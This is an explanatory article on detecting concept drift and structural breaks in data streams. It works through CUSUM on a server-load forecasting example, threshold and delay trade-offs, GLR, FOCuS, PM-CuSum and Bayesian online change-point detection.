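# Detecting concept drift and structural breaks in data streams: CUSUM, Bayesian online change-point detection, and the cost of false restarts and late detection

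## What a break in a data stream is and how a detector can fail

Change-point detection is the branch of statistics that finds when the process behind a sequence of observations changes. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace it to quality control, where Walter Shewhart and then E. S. Page looked for ways to raise an alarm when measurements from a production process went out of bounds. A form of the same problem arises in machine learning, where a predictive model learns from past data and some of what it learned stops being true when the process that produced those data changes.

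Engineers might use a model to forecast the processor load on a group of servers so that they can have enough machines ready. Every hour, the model receives the latest load, the number of customer requests and the time of day, and predicts the load ahead. One night, the engineers install a new version of the software that needs more processor time for each request. The model's inputs don't include the upgrade, and from the next morning its forecasts are too low.

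In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) studied a forecaster of this kind at the bank ING, using sixteen series of processor and memory use from eight machines. They name software and hardware updates as a known cause of fundamental changes in such data. ING retrained its models every month. When the researchers retrained only after a detector signalled a change, the number of retrainings fell by half to two thirds. For fifteen of the sixteen series, the average forecast error stayed within 7 percent of the error under the monthly schedule.

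The hourly readings form a data stream: observations that arrive one after another and that an algorithm must process as they come, without storing the whole past. The night of the upgrade is a change point, or structural break, a time at which the distribution that generates the data changes abruptly. The stretch between two change points is a regime. A detector condenses the observations so far into a single number, which rises as evidence of a change builds up, and it raises an alarm when that number reaches a preset value, the threshold. One response to the alarm is a restart, which means discarding the model's past data and learning afresh. (ING did not go that far. Its retraining used all the data available, old and new.)

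Load also rises and falls constantly without any change of regime. MOA's *Dealing with Change*, a chapter on a software package for mining data streams, counts a shift as change only when the statistical properties of the data move by more than chance would explain. Regular cycles are hard to classify under this definition. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) treats hot summers and cool winters as part of the concept, not as drift, while MOA lists the seasons as an example of recurrent change. The classification depends largely on the model's inputs. A forecaster that receives the hour of the day can learn the nightly lull as part of the normal pattern, but without that input, every evening would look like a new regime.

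### Which part of the distribution changes

Let x stand for the inputs, here the requests and the hour, and y for the target, the load. The joint distribution of the two splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

The first factor, P(x), describes which inputs occur and how often, and the second, P(y|x), describes how load depends on them. If an advertising campaign doubles the traffic while each request uses as much processor time as before, only P(x) changes, which is called covariate shift. The upgrade causes concept drift, a change in P(y|x), because a thousand requests at noon now produce more load than they did last week. Covariate shift and concept drift can happen on the same night.

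A processor at 80 percent load may be serving more requests, or requests that each need more computation. The load curve alone cannot separate the two cases, as *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (2022) notes for a different kind of forecast. Only the request count can distinguish them.

The split also depends on which variables the model receives. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) point out that a change in an unobserved cause can alter the associations among observed variables. The software version is such a cause, and because it is not an input to the forecaster, the upgrade appears as a change in P(y|x). Had the version number been an input, the same upgrade would formally count as a change in P(x), but this would have helped little because the model would have had no data on the new version.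 Barboza and colleagues give a similar example of a car detector trained only on sunny days and then used in snow. The concept of a car has not changed, but the training data included no cars in snow.

Authors use the term "concept drift" differently. In the wide sense, it means any change in P(x, y), and Barboza and colleagues find that most definitions are of this kind. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, mentions a narrower usage but adopts the wide one, partly because a growing number of publications do so and partly because both P(x) and P(y|x) carry information about the environment. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, reserve "drift" for a change in P(y|x). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) also requires P(x) to stay the same. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept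 Drift*, report that some authors call an abrupt change "concept shift" and keep "drift" for slow changes.

From here on, I use "concept drift" in the narrow sense of a change in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) also changes. Such a change makes the learned relation itself wrong. The table gives the synonyms a reader is likely to meet, including the terms from *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), which uses "dataset shift" as the umbrella term, and "pure covariate drift" from *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015).

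| What changes | Name from here on | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| The relation between inputs and target | Concept drift | Real drift, concept shift, output drift |
| The inputs only | Covariate shift | Virtual drift, data drift, input drift, pure covariate drift |
| The joint distribution, in any way | Change in distribution | Concept drift (wide sense), dataset shift |

Changes also differ in speed. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes each change by its width, the number of observations between its start and its completion. An abrupt change has width zero, as when the engineers upgrade every server in one night. In a gradual change, the old and new regimes coexist for a while, as when the engineers send a growing share of the traffic to upgraded machines. In an incremental change, only one regime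 exists at any time and it shifts little by little, as with a slow memory leak. A recurring change brings back an earlier regime, as when the engineers withdraw the upgrade. MOA suggests building a new model from scratch after an abrupt change and recalibrating the existing one during a gradual change. After a recurring change, discarded data from the earlier regime would be useful again.

### Two errors and one threshold

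Suppose the detector raises an alarm on an ordinary busy Thursday. Nothing has changed, so this is a false alarm, and the restart that follows is a false restart. It deletes, say, eight weeks of valid history and leaves the forecaster with one afternoon of data to learn from. The forecaster will have no weekend data until Saturday and no month-end data until the month ends. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) observes that the usual detectors signal a change without indicating how much new data a reliable retraining needs.

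A false restart can also follow a correct alarm, as when the advertising campaign changes the distribution of requests but the relation the model has learned still holds. A faulty sensor is worse because, as Sadeghian and colleagues note, a detector that monitors the error rate can mistake corrupted inputs for real drift, and retraining then fits the model to corrupted data. They criticise most work on adaptation for considering only retraining, when operators also alert a colleague or return to an earlier version of the model.

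Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* that even a perfect detector, with no false alarms and no delay, may not give the most accurate model, because a real change can be so slight that adapting to it loses more knowledge than it gains. On a stream of airline data, a standard detector raised 36 alarms and the model's accuracy was 48.64 percent. Their method, which adjusts the threshold as it runs, raised three alarms, and accuracy rose to 58.31 percent. The fewer alarms may not explain all of that gain, because after each alarm the method also runs three candidate models side by side and keeps the best.

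Restarts can also help a lot. In *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026), a learner that restarted on alarms had an average regret (roughly, its extra loss against the best choice in each segment) of 542 on a drifting version of the covtype data, compared with 1,564 for the same learner without restarts. On a stream of electricity data, restarting did worse, with a regret of 495 to 550 with restarts and 432 to 449 without them.

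The opposite error is an alarm that comes late or not at all. The forecaster then keeps learning from a regime that has ended. Each new hour of data is added to eight weeks of readings from the old software, so the forecasts adjust far too slowly. One of ING's machines had short, sudden changes in load, and the detector missed some of them. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suspect this happened because the detector is idle after every alarm while it collects new reference data. For memory use on that machine, the forecast error was 19.2 percent higher with the detector than with monthly retraining.

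The mean time to false alarm is the expected number of observations until an alarm when nothing ever changes. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) and much of the literature call it the average run length. With hourly data, a mean of 1,000 observations gives one false alarm about every six weeks on a single series, but one every two or three days across sixteen series. A long mean time to false alarm is easier to achieve than a small probability of ever raising one. According to Moen, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *gridcp*, a constant threshold often suffices for a long mean time, whereas keeping the probability small typically requires a threshold that keeps growing as the stream gets longer.

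Detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm it causes. Even a good detector can have a long delay if the change is small. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulate a series whose mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to see in a plot, and the alarm comes about 500 observations later, or three weeks in hourly data. The average delay can also make a detector look better than it is, because it leaves out the changes the detector misses. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore insist on reading the delay together with the share of changes detected.

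Lowering the threshold makes both true and false alarms come sooner. Load is noisy, so even in a stable regime a run of busy hours raises the detection statistic for a while before it falls back. After the upgrade the statistic keeps rising, but for the first few hours the rise looks the same as one caused by a busy spell. A low threshold catches the upgrade early, but the statistic also reaches it during ordinary busy spells, which shortens the mean time to false alarm. Raising the threshold enough to avoid nearly all of these false alarms delays detection of the upgrade. This trade-off applies to CUSUM, Page's running sum of evidence, as much as to newer methods.

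In practice, people often set the false-alarm rate first and accept the resulting delay. *focus and focus-cpt* (Romano, Ward and colleagues, 2026) simulates 500 series of 100,000 observations with no change in them, records the highest value of the statistic in each, and sets the threshold so that only 1 percent of those peaks exceed it. This controls false alarms only to the extent that the simulation matches the real data. In another of the paper's examples, the background moves slowly up and down, as server load does every day, and a detector that assumes a fixed background reacts to the movement.

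Comparing two detectors at a single threshold each is unfair, since one may be set more cautiously than the other. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) instead plots a curve of mean time to false alarm against detection delay for each detector. Changing the threshold moves a detector along its curve, and a better detector has a shorter delay for the same mean time to false alarm.

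### Detecting online and looking back

All of this concerns online detection, where the detector has to decide while the data are still arriving. Retrospective detection, also called offline detection, looks for breaks in a finished series. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) distinguishes the two by their goals. Online detection aims for a short delay with few false alarms, while retrospective detection tests whether there was a change, locates it, and measures how certain the location is. A retrospective analyst has plenty of data on both sides of every candidate break, but on the morning after the upgrade, an online detector has only a handful of readings taken since the change.

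Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026) retrospectively analysed performance measurements of software from Oracle, SAP and MongoDB in *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*. Fourteen experts marked suspected changes in 1,500 series. They largely agreed, but not fully, even though they could see each series in full, so the "true" change points in real data are partly a matter of judgement.

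Rerunning a retrospective method whenever an observation arrives makes it an online one, but Moen and colleagues warn that each run typically takes more computation as the stream grows. Detection is also delayed. *Change Point Detection in Software Performance Testing* (2020), which describes the system at MongoDB, explains that the algorithm needs at least three data points from the change onwards. Because of this and other limitations, engineers typically got an alert five or six days after the code change that caused it.

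### What to monitor

A detector monitors a sequence of numbers, and the changes it can find depend on which sequence is chosen. The simplest is the raw data. ING's detector compared features of the load series, such as its variance and autocorrelation, between an eight-week reference window and the latest two weeks. The bank's rules on extracting output had excluded detectors that track the forecaster's performance. Monitoring the inputs does not require true values of the target. But Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, judge methods that monitor the distribution to be more prone to false alarms, and such a method will respond to the advertising campaign as readily as to the upgrade.

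The model's errors are closer to what the engineers care about. If the forecasts stay good through the campaign, the errors stay small and the detector raises no alarm. But calculating the errors requires the true values, and the true value for a two-week forecast is only available two weeks after the forecast is made. Errors also don't reveal changes that leave the current model's accuracy intact. Hinder and colleagues consider the link between a model's loss and real drift vague and dependent on the kind of model. They generally advise against loss-based detection when the aim is to monitor a system rather than keep a predictor accurate.

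Gradients, like errors, require true values, but they also indicate which parameter is off. For each observation, the gradient of the error with respect to the model's parameters shows which way each parameter would have to move to reduce the error, and how strongly the error responds. While the model fits its regime, these corrections roughly cancel. One hour the correction to processor use per request is slightly upward, and the next hour it is slightly downward. After the upgrade, it is upward nearly every hour. A week that is merely noisier than usual makes the errors larger, but the corrections still go in both directions and their average stays near zero.

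## CUSUM on a shift of known size

Engineers need a rule for when the readings they monitor should raise an alarm. Page published the best-known one in 1954, in a paper on the continuous inspection of factory output. Inspectors then used Shewhart's control chart, plotting each measurement and raising an alarm when one fell outside fixed limits. The chart quickly catches a machine that is badly out of adjustment, but it ignores earlier measurements, so a machine that is only slightly off can produce many items before one triggers an alarm. Page's rule instead adds up the evidence from successive measurements. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that Page and Shewhart wanted schemes that were easy to run and performed well. Other statisticians later proved that Page's scheme is optimal.

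### The recursion

Let f0 be the density of the readings before the change and f1 the density afterwards, and suppose for now that both are known. For each reading x, the log-likelihood ratio is

z = log( f1(x) / f0(x) )

The score z is positive if the reading is more probable in the new regime and negative if it is more probable in the old one. If the change came just before reading k, the evidence for it at time t is the sum of z from reading k to reading t. Since k is unknown, Page's statistic W_t is the largest of these sums over all possible k, including an empty sum of zero for the case where no change has happened yet.

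Searching through every k at every step would be slow, but there is a shortcut. A new reading adds the same z_t to all the sums, so the largest one stays the largest unless it falls below zero, and then the empty sum takes its place. Therefore

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + z_t), with W_0 = 0

and the detector raises an alarm when W_t ≥ h, where h is the threshold. This is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It needs to store only one number, however long the stream gets.

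The method works because the average of z is negative before the change and positive after it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(f1‖f0) is the average of log( f1(x) / f0(x) ) when x comes from f1. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. After the change, W gains D(f1‖f0) per reading on average. Before the change, the average of z is −D(f0‖f1), so the sum drifts down.

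CUSUM keeps the sum from falling below zero because of that downward drift. Without this limit, a sum that lost half a unit an hour would be more than 4,000 units below zero after a year of stable operation. If a change then made it rise by half a unit an hour, it would take another year to get back to zero.

### Eleven hours of forecast errors

For the server forecaster, let x be the actual load in an hour minus the forecast, divided by the usual standard deviation of that difference. Assume that x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before the upgrade. Afterwards the forecasts are too low by one standard deviation, so the mean becomes 1. The log-likelihood ratio is then

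z = x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = x − 1/2

Each hour adds the error minus a half. In the made-up readings below, the upgrade takes place between hours 5 and 6.

| Hour | Error x | x − 1/2 | Plain sum | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 1.1 |
| 5 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.9 |
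| 7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

An ordinary busy spell in hours 3 and 4 raises W to 1.1, and one quiet hour brings it back to zero. After the upgrade, W rises with only one small drop, and with h = 4 the alarm comes in hour 11, on the sixth reading of the new regime. No single reading is enough to reveal the change, since the highest is 2.3 and about one reading in ninety in the old regime is at least that high. The plain sum has reached only 2.5 by hour 11 because it still includes the deficit of 2.0 from the first five hours. W was last at zero in hour 5, which gives a rough date for the change.

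### What a higher threshold costs

With h = 2.5 the alarm would have come in hour 8. To see what the earlier alarm costs, one needs the average behaviour of W, for which the statistician David Siegmund derived a good approximation. Suppose the readings are normal with standard deviation 1 and the sum moves by Δ per reading on average. Let b = h + 1.166, where the constant allows for the sum jumping past its boundaries instead of landing exactly on them. Starting from zero, the average number of readings until an alarm is about

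( e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1 ) / (2Δ²)

Before the upgrade, Δ = −1/2, which gives a mean time to false alarm of 2(e^b − b − 1). After it, Δ = 1/2, which gives a delay of 2(e^(−b) + b − 1). For h = 5, b is 6.166 and e^b is about 476.3, so the mean time to false alarm is 2(476.3 − 6.166 − 1), or about 938 hours. Since e^(−b) is only about 0.002, the delay is about 2(0.002 + 6.166 − 1), or 10.3 hours.

| Threshold h | Mean time to false alarm | In calendar time | Delay |
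|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 338 hours | 2 weeks | 8.3 hours |
| 5 | 938 hours | 39 days | 10.3 hours |
| 8 | 19,100 hours | 2.2 years | 16.3 hours |

At h = 2.5, there would be a false alarm about every three days. A Shewhart chart with the same 938-hour average between false alarms needs a limit of 3.07. Only 1.9 percent of readings in the new regime exceed that limit, so the chart takes 52 hours on average to detect the upgrade, five times as long as CUSUM.

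Going from h = 5 to h = 8 makes false alarms twenty times rarer and costs only six hours of delay. The mean time to false alarm grows exponentially with h while the delay grows in a straight line, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the mean time. This holds well beyond the Gaussian case. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, give the general law. If γ is the required mean time to false alarm, then as γ grows, the worst-case delay of any detector is at least about

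log γ / D(f1‖f0)

and CUSUM attains this bound. In the server example D is 1/2, so each tenfold increase in γ adds 2 × 2.3 = 4.6 hours. For a shift of δ standard deviations D is δ²/2, so a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

The law holds in the limit of large γ and can be far off at moderate γ. It gives a delay of 13.7 hours instead of 10.3 for γ = 938, and 19.7 hours instead of 16.3 for γ = 19,100. The gap here stays at about 3.4 hours, so it matters less as γ grows. But for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation and γ = 1,000, the law gives about 1,380 readings, while Siegmund's approximation gives only about 240. The law is more useful for estimating how much a stricter threshold would add to the delay than for predicting the delay itself.

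### Why a false alarm always comes in the end

Wang and Xie explain the exponential growth by cutting the path of W into excursions, each of which starts at zero and ends back at zero or at the threshold h. In the old regime, the ratio f1(x)/f0(x) averages exactly 1, because averaging it under f0 cancels the denominator and leaves the total probability under f1. A standard inequality for products of such ratios implies that a single excursion reaches h with probability at most e^(−h). A false alarm therefore takes at least e^h excursions on average, and each excursion lasts at least one reading.

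It follows that setting h = log γ guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least γ for any pair of known distributions. The guarantee is conservative. In the server example, γ = 1,000 hours gives h = 6.9, but the mean time to false alarm at that threshold is about 6,400 hours, with a delay of 14 hours. A threshold of about 5.1 would give the 1,000 hours the engineers asked for and reduce the delay to 10.5 hours.

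A CUSUM detector left running will eventually raise a false alarm, because every excursion has the same small chance of reaching the threshold, and the chance that none of them does shrinks towards zero as they accumulate. The same is true of any detector with a finite mean time to false alarm, since even a small probability of never raising one would make the mean infinite.

Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, report that for independent readings and high thresholds, the time to a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed. With h = 5, the chance of a false alarm is 10 percent in the first 100 hours and 63 percent in the first 39 days, and a false alarm is almost certain within a year. With h = 8, the chance within a year is 37 percent, and keeping it small indefinitely would require a threshold that grows with time. If readings are dependent,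 the time to a false alarm may not be exponentially distributed, and Polunchenko and colleagues warn that the mean alone may then describe the risk poorly.

### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

The delay depends on the value of W when the change occurs. If a busy spell has just raised W to 3, the alarm will come sooner than if W is zero. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a detector by its worst case, the longest average delay over all possible change times and all possible readings before the change. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that the worst case for CUSUM is a change that occurs when W is zero. The delays in the table above assume this start, so they are worst-case figures.

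Lorden proved that CUSUM is the best detector by his criterion in the limit of very rare false alarms. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that, for any required mean time to false alarm, no detector that meets the requirement has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM with its threshold set to give exactly that mean time.

The proof assumes that the readings are independent and that both f0 and f1 are known. The server meets neither condition. Busy hours tend to follow one another, so the errors are correlated and W climbs higher in ordinary busy spells than it would if the readings were independent. With h = 5, false alarms would come more often than once every 39 days. The engineers also can't know f1, because they don't know in advance how much more processor time the new version will need. The normal distribution may be wrong too. If the data contain outliers, a single reading of 6 adds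 5.5 to W and sets off the alarm on its own.

Albert Shiryaev had posed the problem differently in the early 1960s. In his Bayesian version the change time is random, and each hour brings the change with the same known probability ρ. The best detector keeps the change time's average delay as short as possible while limiting the probability that the alarm comes before the change. Shiryaev proved that this detector tracks p, the probability that the change has already happened, and raises an alarm when p reaches a fixed level. Each hour it first allows for a change in that hour, replacing p with

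p′ = p + (1 − p)ρ

Then it weighs the new reading by its likelihood ratio L = f1(x)/f0(x):

new p = p′L / ( p′L + 1 − p′ )

Suppose p is 10 percent, ρ is 1 percent and the next error is 1.4. Then p′ is 10.9 percent, L is e^0.9, or about 2.46, and p rises to 23 percent.

Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Shiryaev's detector on the same shift from mean 0 to mean 1, with ρ = 0.01. The average delay was 8.9 readings when 5.9 percent of alarms were false, 13.9 when 0.56 percent were, and 18.6 when 0.056 percent were. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about five readings to the delay, much as with CUSUM, because both delays grow logarithmically as false alarms become rarer. Unlike CUSUM, Shiryaev's detector requires the engineer to supply ρ.

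Statisticians disagree about which criterion suits practice. Polunchenko and colleagues find Lorden's too pessimistic because it combines the worst change time with the worst history. They prefer Moshe Pollak's criterion, which takes the worst change time but averages over the readings before it. Nobody had found the exact optimum for Pollak's criterion when they wrote. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential Change Detection Revisited*, defends Lorden by showing that Shiryaev's and Pollak's criteria both assume that the timing of the change does not depend on the data observed so far. This assumption is often false. For example, engineers may well pick a quiet night for the upgrade, after load has run below the forecast for several hours. W will then be at zero, which is Lorden's worst case.

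There is a further complication for a detector that runs for years and starts again after each false alarm. If the real change comes only after many such cycles, Polunchenko and colleagues report, the shortest average delay belongs to a close relative of CUSUM, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change times, where CUSUM picks the largest:

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × f1(x_t)/f0(x_t), with R_0 = 0

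So even with independent data and known distributions, CUSUM is the exact optimum only for Lorden's question.

### When the size of the shift is unknown

Suppose the engineers set up CUSUM for a shift of one standard deviation, with h = 5, but the upgrade shifts the errors by only half that much. The average step after the change is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so only noise can carry W to the threshold. Siegmund's approximation for the delay reduces to b², or 38 hours. A CUSUM designed for the smaller shift, with the same mean time to false alarm, would take 31 hours. If the true shift is a quarter of a standard deviation, W still drifts down after the change, and the delay is about 142 hours, compared with 82 for a CUSUM designed for that shift.

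One remedy is to run several CUSUMs side by side, each for a different shift. The generalised likelihood ratio, or GLR, goes further and considers every shift. For each possible change time, it finds the version of f1 that fits the readings since then best, and it takes the largest log-likelihood ratio that results. For a change in the mean of normal readings with standard deviation 1, the evidence for a change n readings ago is

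(sum of the last n readings)² / (2n)

In the eleven hours above, the last six errors add up to 7.5, so the evidence for a change after hour 5 is 56.25 / 12, or about 4.7. No other starting hour scores higher, so this is the GLR statistic, and the fitted shift is 7.5 / 6 = 1.25. The statistic is slightly above CUSUM's 4.5 and can never be below it, because the shift sizes the GLR maximizes over include exactly one. It is also higher in a stable regime, so the GLR needs a higher threshold for the same mean time to false alarm.

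The larger drawback is computation. Each new reading changes the best-fitting shift for every starting hour, so the GLR has no simple recursion like Page's. Wang and Xie write that, in general, the computation per reading grows at least in proportion to the length of the stream. A common compromise is to consider only change times within the last w readings. For this to remain nearly optimal, w has to be at least log γ divided by the divergence of the smallest shift worth detecting. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation and γ = 1,000, that is about 220 hours.

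FOCuS (Functional Online CuSUM), the method behind the focus-cpt software, searches the whole past quickly by comparing starting hours for all possible shifts at once. If the shift is μ, a new reading x adds μx − μ²/2 to the evidence for every earlier starting hour. The difference in evidence between two starting hours therefore depends only on the readings between them, and later readings can't change it.

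The table shows how this prunes the search. The errors in hours 1 and 2 add up to −0.8. For any upward shift, those two hours make a change at hour 1 less plausible than a change at hour 3, and every later reading adds the same amount to both, so FOCuS can delete hour 1 permanently. By the end of hour 5, only hours 3 and 6 remain in the list of possible starting hours for upward shifts. Hour 3 has more evidence for shifts below 0.87, and hour 6 is better for larger ones. A second list covers downward shifts. On average, the number of starting hours kept grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length, and the natural logarithm of a year of hourly readings is about 9.

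Moen and colleagues achieve the same order of computation with a grid of candidate change times, spaced closely near the present and increasingly far apart in the past. If the change happened d readings ago, and d is no more than about half the stream, the grid always contains a candidate between d/2 and d readings back. Testing only the grid's candidates loses some evidence, and the detection delay can exceed that of a full search by a constant factor. But the grid works with many kinds of test, including tests for changes in variance or regression coefficients.

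### PM-CuSum

A different approach keeps Page's recursion and replaces the unknown f1 with a forecast of the next reading. *Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (Halme, Poor and Koivunen, June 2026) introduces such a method, called Predictive-Mixture CuSum (PM-CuSum). At each step, it computes a probability distribution for the next reading from past readings alone. When the reading arrives, the method computes the log-likelihood ratio from the reading's density under this forecast and its density under f0.

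The forecast never uses the reading it scores, so the ratio still averages 1 in the old regime. The guarantee from the excursions therefore still holds with h = log γ, however bad the forecast is. A bad forecast only delays detection, because the average step after the change is D(f1‖f0) minus the divergence between the true new distribution and the forecast.

It is difficult to choose how many past readings to use. Two hours after the upgrade, the last 128 readings come almost entirely from the old software, while the last two contain no old data but give a very noisy estimate. PM-CuSum makes a separate forecast from each of several windows, such as the last 2, 4, 8, and up to 128 readings, and takes a weighted average of the resulting distributions. After each reading, it multiplies each window's weight by the density that the window's forecast assigned to that reading, then rescales the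 weights to add up to one. It then redistributes a share α of the total weight equally among the windows so that none drops out. In one version, α = 1/(1 + e^W), which is one half when W is zero and approaches zero as evidence builds up and W grows. The weights stay spread out before a change and move from the short windows to the longer ones after it.

PM-CuSum can also account for uncertainty in the estimated mean. Earlier methods estimated the new mean from the last w readings and treated it as exact, so they forecast a normal distribution with variance 1. Halme and colleagues give a full predictive distribution for the same case, with variance 1 + 1/w. With w = 2 and a shift of one standard deviation, a perfect forecast would add an average of 0.5 to W per reading. The forecast with variance 1 adds 0.25 less than that on average, and the wider one about 0.20 less.

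For common parametric families, Halme and colleagues prove that the worst-case delay of PM-CuSum is log γ / D(f1‖f0) plus a remainder of order (log log γ)². The leading term is the same as if f1 were known. For window-limited CUSUM, an earlier method that uses a single window, the remainder is of order √(log γ), which is larger once γ is large enough. At γ = 5,000, however, (log log γ)² is about 4.6 and √(log γ) is about 2.9. Both are also multiplied by unknown constants, so the practical case for PM-CuSum has to come from simulation.

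In the first simulation, the detectors monitored either 5 or 100 series at once. The readings were independent and standard normal, and at time 100 the vector of means moved a distance of 1 from zero. The simulation compared PM-CuSum with a set of window-limited CUSUMs run in parallel, which raised an alarm as soon as any of them reached the threshold. Both methods used plug-in forecasts and the same seven windows, from 2 to 128. PM-CuSum with the varying α had the shortest average delay at every mean time to false alarm, with both 5 and 100 series. The versions with a fixed α (1/50 and 1/1,000) also had shorter delays than the parallel CUSUMs on 100 series, but on 5 series too large a fixed α made the delay longer. As Moustakides warned, a simulation like this one, which places the change at a time unrelated to the data, favours detectors designed for that assumption.

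In the second simulation, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 of the 100 series shifted, always by a total distance of 1. Halme and colleagues used 2,000 simulations to set each detector's threshold so that the mean time to a false alarm was 5,000 readings. PM-CuSum combined two kinds of forecast, one suited to a shift in a few series and the other to a shift in most of them. When few series shifted, its detection delay was close to that of the specialised methods by Xie and Siegmund and by Chan. When 50 or 100 shifted, it was faster than the methods designed for sparse changes. In a variant where all 100 series changed and the shifts tended to be upward, only the GLR matched its speed.

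A version of PM-CuSum with plug-in forecasts did much worse, however many series shifted, probably because the forecasts lower the sum by more than the shift raises it. With 100 series, a plug-in forecast from w readings lowers the sum by 100/(2w) per reading on average, while the shift raises it by only 1/2. The sum therefore drifts down even after the change if the window is shorter than 100 readings, as all but the longest of the seven windows are. The full predictive distributions reduce this loss by using information from all the series together. One kind pulls the noisy estimates towards their common average, and the other allows for the chance that a given series has not shifted.

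Like the forms of CUSUM and GLR described here, PM-CuSum still requires a known f0. Wang and Xie consider this reasonable because there is usually plenty of data from before the change, but a forecaster that restarted yesterday has only one day of it. Any error in its estimate of f0 biases every step of the sum. If the true mean is more than half a standard deviation above the estimate, a CUSUM designed for an upward shift of one standard deviation drifts upwards even when nothing has changed.

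## Bayesian online change-point detection on drilling, stock-market and mining data

Engineers who use CUSUM have to describe the old regime in advance, and often the new one too. Bayesian online change-point detection (BOCPD) instead estimates the current regime from the readings since the last change. Because the date of that change is uncertain, it keeps a probability for every possible date. Engineers still have to supply a prior for how often changes happen and what a new regime might look like.

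Adams and MacKay presented the method in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) as a way to forecast the next reading when the world may have just changed, such as when a robot finds a door closed that used to be open. Fearnhead and Liu independently found much the same algorithm in *Online Inference for Multiple Changepoint Problems* (2007). Their version can also simulate the number and positions of all past changes.

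### The recursion

The run length r is the number of readings since the last change point. After 100 readings it could be anything from 0 to 100, and BOCPD stores a probability for each value. At each step the run length either grows by one or drops to 0. Shiryaev's detector tracks a single probability that a change has happened, whereas BOCPD divides that probability among the possible times of the change and keeps running after the first one.

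The hazard rate H is the prior probability that the current run ends at the next step. If a change is equally likely at every step, H is a constant 1/λ, where λ is the expected number of steps between changes. H can also depend on the age of the run, for example if a machine becomes more likely to fail as its parts wear out. In that case, H(τ) is the probability that a run lasts exactly τ steps, divided by the probability that it lasts at least τ steps.

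For every run length, the algorithm predicts the next reading from the last r readings alone. Suppose that readings are normal with standard deviation 1, and that the prior for the mean of a regime is normal with mean 0 and variance 100. If the last r readings add up to S, the prediction is a normal distribution with

mean S / (r + 0.01) and variance 1 + 1 / (r + 0.01)

With r = 0 this is N(0, 101), the prior predictive, or the forecast for a regime with no data yet. One reading reduces the variance to 1.99, and ten reduce it to 1.10. The algorithm needs to store only a count and a sum for each run length. Adams and MacKay use the same shortcut for a broad class of distributions, including the Poisson distribution for counts.

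Let w_r be the current probability of run length r, and let π_r be the density that its prediction gave to the reading that has just arrived. The update has two parts:

growth: new weight of r + 1 = w_r × π_r × (1 − H)

change: new weight of 0 = the sum over all r of w_r × π_r × H

The algorithm then divides all the weights by their total so that they add up to one. Probability shifts toward the runs that predicted the reading well. The algorithm adds the reading to each run's count and sum, and starts a new run with only the prior.

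BOCPD forecasts by averaging the predictions of all the runs, weighted by their probabilities. If it assigns a 60 percent probability to a change having just occurred, the forecast is a 60–40 mixture of the predictions for the new regime and the old. This doesn't require an alarm, which is needed only when someone has to act, for example by restarting a separate model.

The list of run lengths grows by one at every step, so the total computation grows with the square of the stream's length. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the run lengths in the tail of the distribution once their combined probability is below 10⁻⁴. The average computation per reading then depends on the typical run length instead of the length of the stream, though the worst case is no better. Fearnhead and Liu reduce the list by random resampling, which introduces small errors.

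### Three historical data sets

Adams and MacKay tried the algorithm on three well-known series, each with a constant hazard.

| Data | What changes | Prior for a new regime | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,050 magnetic readings from a well | Mean of a normal distribution | Mean 115,000, standard deviation 10,000 | 250 readings |
| Daily Dow Jones returns, July 1972 to June 1975 | Variance of a normal distribution with mean 0 | Gamma distribution for 1/variance, a = 1, b = 10⁻⁴ | 250 trading days |
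| British coal-mine explosions that killed ten or more men, 1851 to 1962 | Weekly rate of a Poisson process | Gamma distribution for the rate, a = b = 1 | 1,000 weeks |

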